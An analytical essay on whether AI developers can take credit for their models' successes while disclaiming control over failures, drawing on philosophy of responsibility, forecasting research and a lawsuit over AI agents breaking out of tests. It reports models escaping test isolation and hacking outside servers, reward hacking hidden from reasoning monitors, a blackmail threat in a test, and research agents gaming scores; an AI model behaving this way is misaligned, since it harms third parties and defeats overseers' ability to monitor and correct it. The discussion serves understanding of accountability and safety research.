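Suppose a model breaks out of its test in 5 percent of runs without monitoring software and in 1 percent of runs with it. A developer that leaves the software off raises the probability of a break-out by four percentage points. If extra training raises the model's chance of solving an open problem from 1 percent to 5 percent, the developer has as much control over the proof as over the break-out.

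How much control a developer appears to have had depends on the alternative used for comparison. Compared with never building the model, it had complete control over both the proof and the break-out, since neither would have happened. Compared with a small change to the test, it may have had little control over either. A developer can therefore reintroduce the asymmetry unnoticed by comparing its success with a world in which the model does not exist and its failure with a world in which staff took one more precaution. Under the parity principle, it must use the same kind of comparison for both.

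The same reasoning applies to what a developer foresaw. If foreseeing the general kind of outcome is enough for credit, it is also enough for blame. A developer that argues nobody could have foreseen the exact failure has to ask whether anybody foresaw the exact success for which it claims credit.

Contribution is the developer's share of the work. If a developer asks readers to blame it less for a failure because a contractor misconfigured a test, it must also accept less credit for a success that relied on other people's work. For example, Steven Miller said that OpenAI's sphere-packing proof used an argument from 2016.

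Blame usually also requires some fault, such as carelessness, and credit usually also requires some merit, such as skill. Supporters of the principle can accept this as long as people judge the carelessness or skill by what the developer did and knew beforehand, not by how things turned out.

### The dilemma

The principle leads to an argument against the asymmetry:

1. A developer deserves credit for something its model did only if the developer had enough control over it.
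2. A developer deserves blame for something its model did only if it had enough control over it, and blame requires the same amount of control as credit.
3. Developers have about as much control over their models' failures as over their models' successes.
4. So if developers have enough control to deserve credit for the successes, they cannot use a lack of control to excuse the failures.
5. And if they have too little control to deserve blame for the failures, they have too little to deserve credit for the successes.
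6. Either way, a developer cannot claim credit for its model's successes and excuse its failures by saying that it could not control the model.

The first three steps are premises, and the rest follow from them. The conclusion is fairly narrow, since it rules out one excuse and a developer may have others. It also does not show that any developer is to blame for anything, because a developer could consistently reject blame by giving up credit too, although doing so would make it hard to raise money.

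Anyone who defends the asymmetry has to reject premise 2 or premise 3. Rejecting premise 2 helps developers only if there is a moral reason to require more control for blame than for credit, but the credit–blame asymmetry thesis holds that blame is easier to earn than credit. Premise 3 is a factual claim and is easier to dispute.

### Guidance control

One of the best-known theories of the control that responsibility requires, set out by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in the 1990s, supports Premise 2. In one of their examples, Sally steers a dual-control car to the right. Had she tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have taken over and turned the car right anyway. Sally still guided the car to the right, even though she could not have made it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and argue that responsibility requires no more control than that.

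Guidance control has two elements (Ovenden, 2018, *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*). First, the process that produces the action must respond suitably to reasons. Roughly, the agent must be able to recognise good reasons for acting differently and to act on at least some of them. Second, the process must be the agent's own, which it becomes when the agent sees themselves as the agent of whatever behaviour processes of that kind produce. Fischer and Ravizza call this "taking responsibility" for a mechanism.

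Neither element refers to whether the action is good or bad. Sally needs the same control over the car to deserve thanks for steering around a child as to deserve blame for hitting one.

For an agent to be responsible for a later event, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the event be sensitive to what the agent does. The escape of a model tested with fewer safeguards can meet this condition. The managers who decided to reduce the safeguards could have responded to reasons for keeping them, and whether the model escaped depended partly on their decision.

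The idea of taking responsibility bears most directly on the asymmetry between credit and blame, because people take responsibility for a kind of process rather than for each result separately. When OpenAI called a proof that its model had found autonomously "our new result", it took something like responsibility for the process that produced the proof. It would be odd to disclaim that responsibility whenever the same process produced a bad result.

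This is only an analogy, because Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people and the mechanisms of their own minds. A developer might also reply that a model uses a different mechanism when it works on geometry than when it attacks a computer in a security test. Fischer and Ravizza rely largely on intuition to tell one kind of mechanism from another, so their theory does not settle whether the developer is right.

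Other critics have found a gap in the first element. A person can have guidance control and still act against a reason they could not have recognised, and it seems wrong to blame them for that. The parity principle avoids this problem by treating knowledge as a separate question.

### AlphaGo's move 37

Developers often say that they could not have foreseen a failure. But people give them credit for successes that they did not foresee either.

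In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone where hardly any professional would have played, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. The move proved strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

Nobody at DeepMind had planned the move. The team had trained the program to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play versions of itself. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, but rated the move highly after searching through the positions that might follow. DeepMind's researchers still received the credit. David Silver, who led the research, won the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing, a major award in computer science, for advances in computer game-playing.

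If the researchers still get credit for move 37 even though they did not know about it in advance, then a developer should not escape blame for a particular break-in just because it did not know about that in advance. In both cases the developer may have had good reason to expect that kind of result. DeepMind built a program to find strong moves and could expect some of them to surprise people.

AlphaGo lost the fourth game after replying badly to Lee's 78th move, which it had also considered very unlikely. No one had planned the bad reply either, and it came from the same design and training as move 37. Nobody deserved moral blame for a lost board game, but it would have been strange for DeepMind to take credit for move 37 and attribute the loss to the program alone.

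A defender of the asymmetry can answer that DeepMind was trying to produce strong moves, whereas no developer is trying to produce break-ins. That is a fair point, but it is about control rather than foresight. People usually have more control over what they aim for, because they can keep adjusting until they get it. If so, the developer's excuse is that it had less control over the failure, and it must show that it did.

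### Ownership without liability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum noticed that software companies took the benefits of their products but avoided responsibility for them. Her *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) described four barriers that keep people from being held accountable for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applied the four barriers to machine learning.

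She called the barrier closest to the asymmetry "ownership without liability". Companies claimed strong property rights in their programs but used licences to deny responsibility for what the programs did. Customers accepted these terms by opening the package or clicking a button, usually without reading them. Owners of other kinds of property tend to have liability as well as rights, as when a landlord who collects rent is also responsible for a rotten staircase.

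Nissenbaum's argument is about benefit, though, while the parity principle is about control, and a company can own and profit from something it controls poorly. Her argument therefore supports a duty to answer for harm more than it supports blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the question of who has to pay, and that Nissenbaum was trying to draw attention to answerability instead. A developer that profits from a model would at least owe the public an explanation when the model does damage, even if the developer was not at fault.

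Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Nissenbaum wrote that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary system that detects skin cancer and was 94 percent accurate in tests. Its developers can say they expected the misdiagnoses if it does as well in use, and can call the shortfall a bug if it does much worse. But both the 94 percent and the remaining 6 percent measure the same system. Developers who present the 94 percent as their achievement cannot dismiss the 6 percent as inevitable, because they decided that the system was good enough to use.

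Cooper and colleagues concede that some errors come from the statistical nature of machine learning. But they point out that an error that once seemed inevitable can start to look like sloppy work when better tools for finding errors exist.

The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for harm to blaming a bullet that helped cause a death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that when developers call their systems intelligent, they imply that the systems act on their own, which makes the systems seem to blame for errors. Developers can thus use the same description to advertise a capability and to excuse a failure. The fourth barrier, the problem of many hands, appears whenever developers and contractors blame one another.

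### "Pass off the blame to machines"

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. At a press conference, he refused to let anyone "pass off the blame to machines", Wells (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. He said that OpenAI had built dangerous models, tested them without adequate monitoring and failed to contain them. Each accusation is against the company, for something its staff did or failed to do before the models got out. In the complaint, the state also dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

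Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice, made an argument closer to Nissenbaum's in its press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It said the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he is suing over, which would take away some of the benefits of ownership as well as the excuse.

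Bonta was less consistent about credit. In a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), he praised the potential of AI models to "achieve scientific breakthroughs" and benefit all Californians. He mentioned the companies only when he turned to safety, where he said they had a moral and a legal responsibility. Taken alone, these remarks reverse the asymmetry, giving the models the credit and the company the blame. If OpenAI is responsible for the break-in because it built and tested the models, it is responsible for the geometry proof for the same reason. As the plaintiff, Bonta had little incentive to give OpenAI credit, just as OpenAI had little incentive to accept blame.

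According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a reasonable complaint about whom California chose to sue. But if sharing a weakness with all other developers partly excuses a developer, then under the parity principle it also deserves less credit for a capability they all share.

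The economist Dean Baker had already taken Bonta's position in a case of AI success. In *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*, Baker (2026) discussed the claim that OpenAI had built its Navier–Stokes proof on the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge. He said he could not judge whether this was true, but that if it was, the culprits were Altman and his company, not the AI. He compared blaming the AI to a husband blaming the whiskey after he gets drunk and beats his wife.

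Baker goes further than the parity principle. He calls AI "beside the point" and holds companies responsible for whatever it does, regardless of how much they controlled or knew. That works well for another of his examples, a politician who used AI to attribute invented words to an opponent, because the politician chose that result. But nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so whether the company is to blame depends on what its staff did earlier and what they could have expected to follow.

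### One standard, different verdicts

A developer can judge a success and a failure by one standard and still take credit for the first and decline blame for the second, just as a teacher can mark two exams by the same scheme and pass only one. The difference is unfair only if it comes from using different standards. The developer may have trained the model for years to do what succeeded and taken every sensible precaution against what went wrong. Another developer may deserve little credit for a proof its model found in one of thousands of scattered attempts, but a good deal of blame for a failure if it ignored a warning.

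Suppose a developer trains a model to find flaws in software. In one test, the developer gives the model 200 programs, and it finds previously unknown flaws in 30. In another, the developer tells the model to break into a practice system with no internet connection. The model finds a flaw in the software that isolates it, gets out and breaks into a stranger's server. The second test resembles the Hugging Face case, which KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described by saying that OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but "not told to leave the building".

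An asymmetric developer would announce that "we have built a model that finds flaws experts missed" and, later, that "the model unexpectedly gained access to an outside system". A consistent one would give the same information both times:

| | Announcing the 30 flaws | Announcing the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What we did | We trained the model to find flaws and gave it 200 programs. | We trained the model to find flaws, told it to attack a practice system and left our monitoring software off. |
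| What we expected | We expected new flaws but did not know where they would be. | We knew that a model this skilled might find a way out but did not know how. |
| Who else contributed | The model used search tools that volunteers had written. | A contractor set up the isolation, and we did not check it. |
| How often it happened | It found new flaws in 30 of 200 programs. | It broke out in one of 5,000 runs. |
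| What we answer for | We take credit for the training, but we did not find the flaws ourselves. | We take the blame for running the test unwatched, but we did not choose the victim. |

The developer could write "the model" instead of "we" in places, provided it did so for both successes and failures. It matters more that the developer reports its own decisions when it announces a failure as well as when it announces a success.

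The verdict would be different if the monitoring software had been on and had stopped the model within a minute, outside experts had checked the isolation, and the flaw had been in a widely trusted program that nobody had reason to doubt. The developer would fill in the same rows and could fairly conclude that it deserved little or no blame, while keeping its credit for the 30 flaws. If descriptions of 25 of those flaws then turned out to have been in the training data, the developer would lose most of that credit too.

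### If developers control failures less

Premise 3 of the dilemma, that developers control failures about as much as successes, is its weakest point. A developer sets targets for what its model should be able to do, measures progress and keeps training until the model meets them. Many failures are problems its tests did not catch. If there is good evidence that developers control capabilities more than failures, they can take more credit than blame without violating the parity principle.

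Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a certain kind of problem from 5 to 65 percent, while the best available precautions would have cut the chance of a break-in from 2 to 1 percent. The developer raised the chance of success by 60 percentage points but could have lowered the chance of failure by only one. It could still deserve substantial blame if the potential harm was very serious, just as it would deserve a lot of credit for raising the chance of curing a common disease by one point.

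The developer would also have to give evidence of the difference. It could publish how often its models fail and succeed, and which precautions it considered and rejected. Calling the failure emergent would not be enough, since many of the successes are emergent too.

Poor control can also be a reason for blame. A driver with bad brakes has little control over whether the car stops in time, but can still choose not to drive it. A developer that knows it cannot reliably prevent a kind of failure is still responsible for deciding to run the test or release the model, and for how it weighed the danger.

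Finally, a developer that relies on this defence has to accept less credit for abilities it did not train for, since it claims much less control over what a model does unexpectedly than over what it trains the model to do. OpenAI did not train the model behind the unit-distance proof specifically for mathematics. That makes the proof a more impressive sign of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's control over it.

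## The case that developers control capabilities more than failures

Developers have a reasonable case for rejecting premise 3 of the dilemma and saying that they control capabilities better than failures. They choose the skills they want and keep the versions of a model that show those skills. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced a new Google model "for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". No company announces that it has been working to make its models deceive or cheat, because no company wants them to.

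### Aims and side effects

When a model cheats on a task, the cheating is usually an unintended side effect of training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks.

Aim matters to credit because credit rewards skill, and people show skill by hitting what they aim at. An archer who hits the bullseye deserves the prize. If another arrow glances off a stone and kills a sheep, the archer can regret that and still keep the prize. Similarly, a developer can be proud that its model programs well and sorry that it sometimes cheats, without contradicting itself.

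The archer may still owe the farmer an explanation, though, because people can control outcomes they don't aim for. A factory owner does not aim to produce smoke but controls how much there is by choosing the fuel and the filters. Negligence almost always involves harm that nobody wanted, and psychologists have found that people readily blame someone for a side effect that person knew about.

Developers also aim at some kinds of safety. If a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons and the model helps anyway, the failure is a missed target rather than a side effect.

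Some capabilities, however, are by-products of more general training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers at around the top 10 percent of test takers. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for the exam and thought the ability came mainly from next-token prediction, the first stage of training. A defender can answer that OpenAI was aiming at general ability, which includes passing exams. That is fair, but critics may then describe failures just as generally. A company that tries to build a model that finds its own ways to reach a goal can expect some of those ways to be bad.

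### Forecasts of training loss

One test of the defence is whether developers can predict capabilities better than failures. An engineer who can say beforehand what a change will do has a better claim to control than one who finds out afterwards. Prediction does not prove control, however, since astronomers predict eclipses without controlling them.

Developers are very good at predicting one thing, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with the formula

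L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computing power used in training. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the error that remains however much computing power the developer adds. OpenAI estimated the constants from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the forecast was accurate.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups and too high for the easiest one.

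Other skills surprised OpenAI. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had described this combination a year earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their co-authors included the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They compared a model's general performance to seasonal averages and its specific skills to the daily weather, which is much harder to forecast. They wrote that predictable loss had turned the development of large models into "more of a predictable engineering process" and made investing in them less risky. But they added that harmful properties such as toxicity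 can grow along with useful ones, and that developers may not know most of what a finished model can do.

A forecast of a model's loss gives little support to the claim that developers control capabilities more than failures, because a model with a lower loss is better at predicting text of every kind, including insults and instructions for crime.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" in a narrower sense than most developers do. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1 percent of the sums right. A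 version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their argument that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance, *p*, of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent. The score barely moves and then leaps, but a developer tracking *p* could have seen the leap coming. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step cyberattack, so tracking the separate steps can warn a developer of dangerous skills as well as useful ones.

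*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that better measures smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. A model's score depends on how these compare with the probability it gives to the right answer, so a forecaster would have to predict both.

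In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, larger models did worse, or scores jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another. Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that better techniques might overcome these problems, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control the conditions tightly.

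*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. Developers therefore seem to choose a general level of ability, and specific skills come with it.

### Forecasts of failures

Developers can demonstrate a capability more easily than they can rule out a failure. One proof shows that a model is able to prove a theorem, but even a thousand harmless conversations don't show that it will never do something dangerous. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, then by a standard statistical rule its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, or three million failures in a billion requests.

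Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to narrow this gap. They estimated the probability that each query in a test would produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest one grew predictably as they added queries. By extending that trend, they could forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

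The method can fail when the public sends kinds of requests that the test did not include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a trial on toxic prompts from real conversations in which the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The same researchers then trained models in a way that made the forecasts much more accurate, with little or no loss of safety or of performance on the models' main task. Developers therefore have some control over how predictable their models' failures are.

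These forecasts answer a different question from capability forecasts. OpenAI used small models to predict how a large one would perform before its training was finished, while Jones and colleagues took a finished model and predicted how it would behave with many more users. The two kinds of research therefore cannot be ranked against each other. But in both, researchers predict broad rates fairly well and specific results badly, which gives little support to the idea that specific capabilities are more predictable than specific failures.

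Developers can train a model, discover what it is good at and then announce it, so they can claim a capability without having predicted it. But a failure that gets through testing may harm users or other people before the developer knows it exists. This difference in timing gives developers more control over capabilities than over failures, and the gap is largest for rare failures.

### One training choice, two results

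Control can also be measured directly, by how much a choice changes the probability of an outcome. Suppose a developer changes the reward in a model's training, and the share of office tasks the model completes rises from 40 to 80 percent. The same change raises the share in which it takes a harmful shortcut, such as deleting files in its way, from 1 to 3 percent.

| | Before the change | After the change | Difference | Share of the final total due to the change |
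|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 1/2 |
| Harmful shortcuts | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2/3 |

Measured by the difference in rates, the choice affected success 20 times as much as harm, as the defence predicts. The last column instead divides the difference by the final rate, (P₁ − P₀)/P₁, as epidemiologists do to estimate what share of disease cases among exposed people is due to the exposure. If the change only added shortcuts and never prevented any, two-thirds of the shortcuts would not have happened without it, compared with half of the successes.

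The difference shows how much the developer's choice mattered overall and is the better guide to whether the change was worth making. But the two-thirds figure is the relevant one when a customer has lost their files and asks whether that choice caused the loss. A low failure rate does not mean the developer had little to do with the failures that occurred.

Neither calculation includes what the developer wanted. It wanted one of the two results, and its choice moved both.

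What the developer wants becomes relevant once it sees the figures. Suppose it could bring harmful shortcuts back down to 1 percent by accepting a success rate of 78 percent. If it knows this and keeps the original settings, it has decided that two percentage points of success are worth 20,000 extra harmful shortcuts in every million tasks, and it can no longer call them an accident. If nobody knows how to reduce the shortcuts, the developer can only choose whether to use the model at all. If it never counted them, whether it can call them an accident depends on whether it should have counted.

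Developers have seen training for capabilities increase traits they did not want. In 2026, OpenAI described on its alignment research blog tests of versions of a model taken from early to late in such training. Researchers wrote documents to teach each version that the grader and another authority preferred different behaviour. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader preferred. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, also during capabilities training, increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions. Neither finding shows how much capability the developer gained from the training.

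### Google's misplaced penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports an accident in one of Google's training runs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour. Google was penalising a model for taking shortcuts, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore reduce its penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

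Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent (main passage quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs are a good guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

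Google did a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google concluded that penalizing the reasoning had made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and did not feed into any public model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

The accident partly supports the developers' defence, because Google wanted fewer shortcuts and got more hidden ones. But it also weakens that defence, because one mistaken setting had a large effect on a failure. Google's staff could identify the setting by comparing two runs, much as they would find out what had improved a skill. They could also draw a practical rule from the accident, and Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

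The accident also shows why aiming at a failure may not be enough. Anyone who counted only how often the model talked about cheating would have thought training was going very well. Measures of capability have the same weakness, since a model that games a programming test looks more skilled than it is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes another case of hidden cheating. After researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, models cheated while writing as if they were really solving the task.

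### Ten failures as targets

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) treated failures the way developers usually treat capabilities, as something to measure and improve. They did this work at Anthropic, with AI agents as the researchers. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests, and small open models from several developers that showed these failures.

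For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests for the failure and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents saw each other's scores and tried again.

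The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent on a test would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on one test and ignoring the rest.

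The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the failures did not disappear. In runs on sycophancy, for instance, agents closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect score when they had all their tools.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, covering seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods and the humans could not, and because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. For the question of control, who won matters less than the fact that many of the methods worked after half an hour of training on one processor.

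A further experiment used an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct it. In about 60 hours and with some 2,400 training examples, they brought its score on a behavioural test to 65 percent. The released version, after its full training, scored 72 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engineering can't address failures. The ten failures were side effects until someone made them engineering targets. Part of the gap in control that developers describe therefore comes from how they divide their effort. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

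Still, the study contains the best evidence for the defence. Its agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no tests. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, so each experiment takes far longer than half an hour. They worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". The agents were themselves caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score.

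Outsiders measure some failures as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a reward hacking rate of 8 percent across 25 scenarios for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons broke through Neon's safeguards on 5.7 percent of single attempts, compared with 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models differ in many ways, but a fourfold gap between products tested in the same month suggests that developers' choices substantially affect this failure. A developer that claims to have little control over it would have to explain why a competitor did better.

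### Credit without understanding

Developers admit that they do not know how their models work. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) collects several of these admissions. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Altman said at a summit in Geneva in 2024 that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the problem of explaining why a model produces what it does. Anthropic could not fully explain why Claude had threatened to blackmail an engineer during a test with invented emails.

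The companies reply that people can control and trust a technology without fully understanding it, and history supports this. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and it deserved credit for a useful drug throughout. But aspirin relieves pain and irritates the stomach by blocking the same group of enzymes, and doctors could observe both effects without knowing about the enzymes. Any trials that justified giving Bayer credit for the relief would also justify holding it responsible for the irritation.

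Developers also learn what effects their choices have without knowing why. In 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the stage of training that gives Gemini models their safety-related traits. The team found that most came from the first stage together with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and that reinforcement learning contributed little. The team had expected a different result, and it warned against assuming that other companies' models follow the same pattern. Still, a developer that knows which stage produces a trait can start there when trying to change it.

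Developers do deserve less credit for a particular result when they can't explain how the model produced it. If nobody at OpenAI can explain why its model tried algebraic number theory on the unit-distance problem, the company deserves more credit for building a system that finds such ideas than for the idea itself. By the same reasoning, the company deserves less blame for the particular way a model escaped a test than for how the company chose to run the test.

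Ignorance about models hurts safety more than capabilities in one respect. Developers can establish that a model has a skill by trying it, but testing alone can hardly rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred million conversations. A good theory of how models work might rule it out. This is a reason to assign developers a smaller share of the blame for rare failures that nobody had thought to test for, provided they looked for failures as hard as the danger warranted.

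Not understanding a model is a weaker excuse for the decision to release it. A developer that knows it does not understand its model still chooses whether to release it, just as a driver who knows the brakes are bad still chooses whether to drive. Amodei published his warning in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 4 the following month. The company may have had good reasons, such as careful testing or the benefits to users, but it could not claim to have believed that it understood the model.

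## The case that blame is easier to earn than credit

Developers can also escape the dilemma by rejecting premise 2, that blame requires as much control as credit. But the best-known argument for unequal standards does not help them, because it implies that blame is easier to earn than credit.

### Carelessness and effort

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, wrote about people who use chatbots to produce text. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

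1. A person can deserve blame for harm they did not intend if they were reckless or negligent.
2. To deserve credit for a good result, a person has to make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.
3. A chatbot lets people produce good text with very little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. So people who use one may deserve little credit when the text does good.
5. But they can be just as careless with a chatbot's text as with their own, so they can deserve as much blame as ever when it does harm.

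Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay on local history and posts it online unread. If readers learn a lot from it, the student deserves little credit. If it accuses a neighbour of a crime that never happened, the student can't avoid blame by pointing out how little work went into it.

This is the credit–blame asymmetry thesis. It reverses the asymmetry in what developers say, because it would often withhold the credit they claim and assign the blame they disown. In the lecture *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, separated people's incentives to claim credit or accept blame from the conditions for deserving them. This distinction explains how both patterns can exist, since developers have obvious incentives to say what they do, while the thesis concerns what people deserve.

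A supporter of the parity principle can accept much of this, since it is easier to commit a fault than to show merit. The remaining difference is that a person can be blamed for forgetting to check a text but hardly ever gets credit for forgetting something, even if it turns out well.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls the argument influential and points out that, if it is right, users who rely more on AI risk more blame and can expect less praise. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) describes users as "losing on both sides".

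Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that researchers submitting an article should say how they used AI and attach their prompts and the resulting text, so that others can judge how much credit the researchers deserve. They had used ChatGPT to brainstorm for their own paper, and they followed this advice.

### An experiment in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in the summer of 2023. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. In one version, Robin had written the post without AI, using information from the internet. In another, an ordinary chatbot had written it. In a third, Robin had used a personalised model, given extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The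 post was either very useful or full of harmful disinformation.

Each participant read one of these six stories and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. Robin was equally careless in all six. The table shows how the average ratings changed with the method, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| | Credit: ordinary chatbot instead of no AI | Credit: personalised model instead of ordinary chatbot | Blame: ordinary chatbot instead of no AI | Blame: personalised model instead of ordinary chatbot |
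|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

In all three countries with usable data, participants gave Robin less credit for writing with the ordinary chatbot than for writing without AI. A programming error made the no-AI stories in Singapore unusable. The personalised model restored much of the lost credit, and in those three countries Robin's credit for using it was not significantly lower than without AI. Some participants explained that the useful post drew on Robin's own ideas and past work.

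The type of model made no significant difference to blame in the United States, the United Kingdom or Singapore. Chinese participants, unlike those in the other three countries, gave Robin no significant extra credit for using the personalised model. They did blame Robin somewhat more for using it, but this difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of AI than for using none, which goes further than the thesis predicts. Earp and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that some participants may have suspected that a personalised model would repeat errors or biases in Robin's own writing. That would not explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using the ordinary chatbot.

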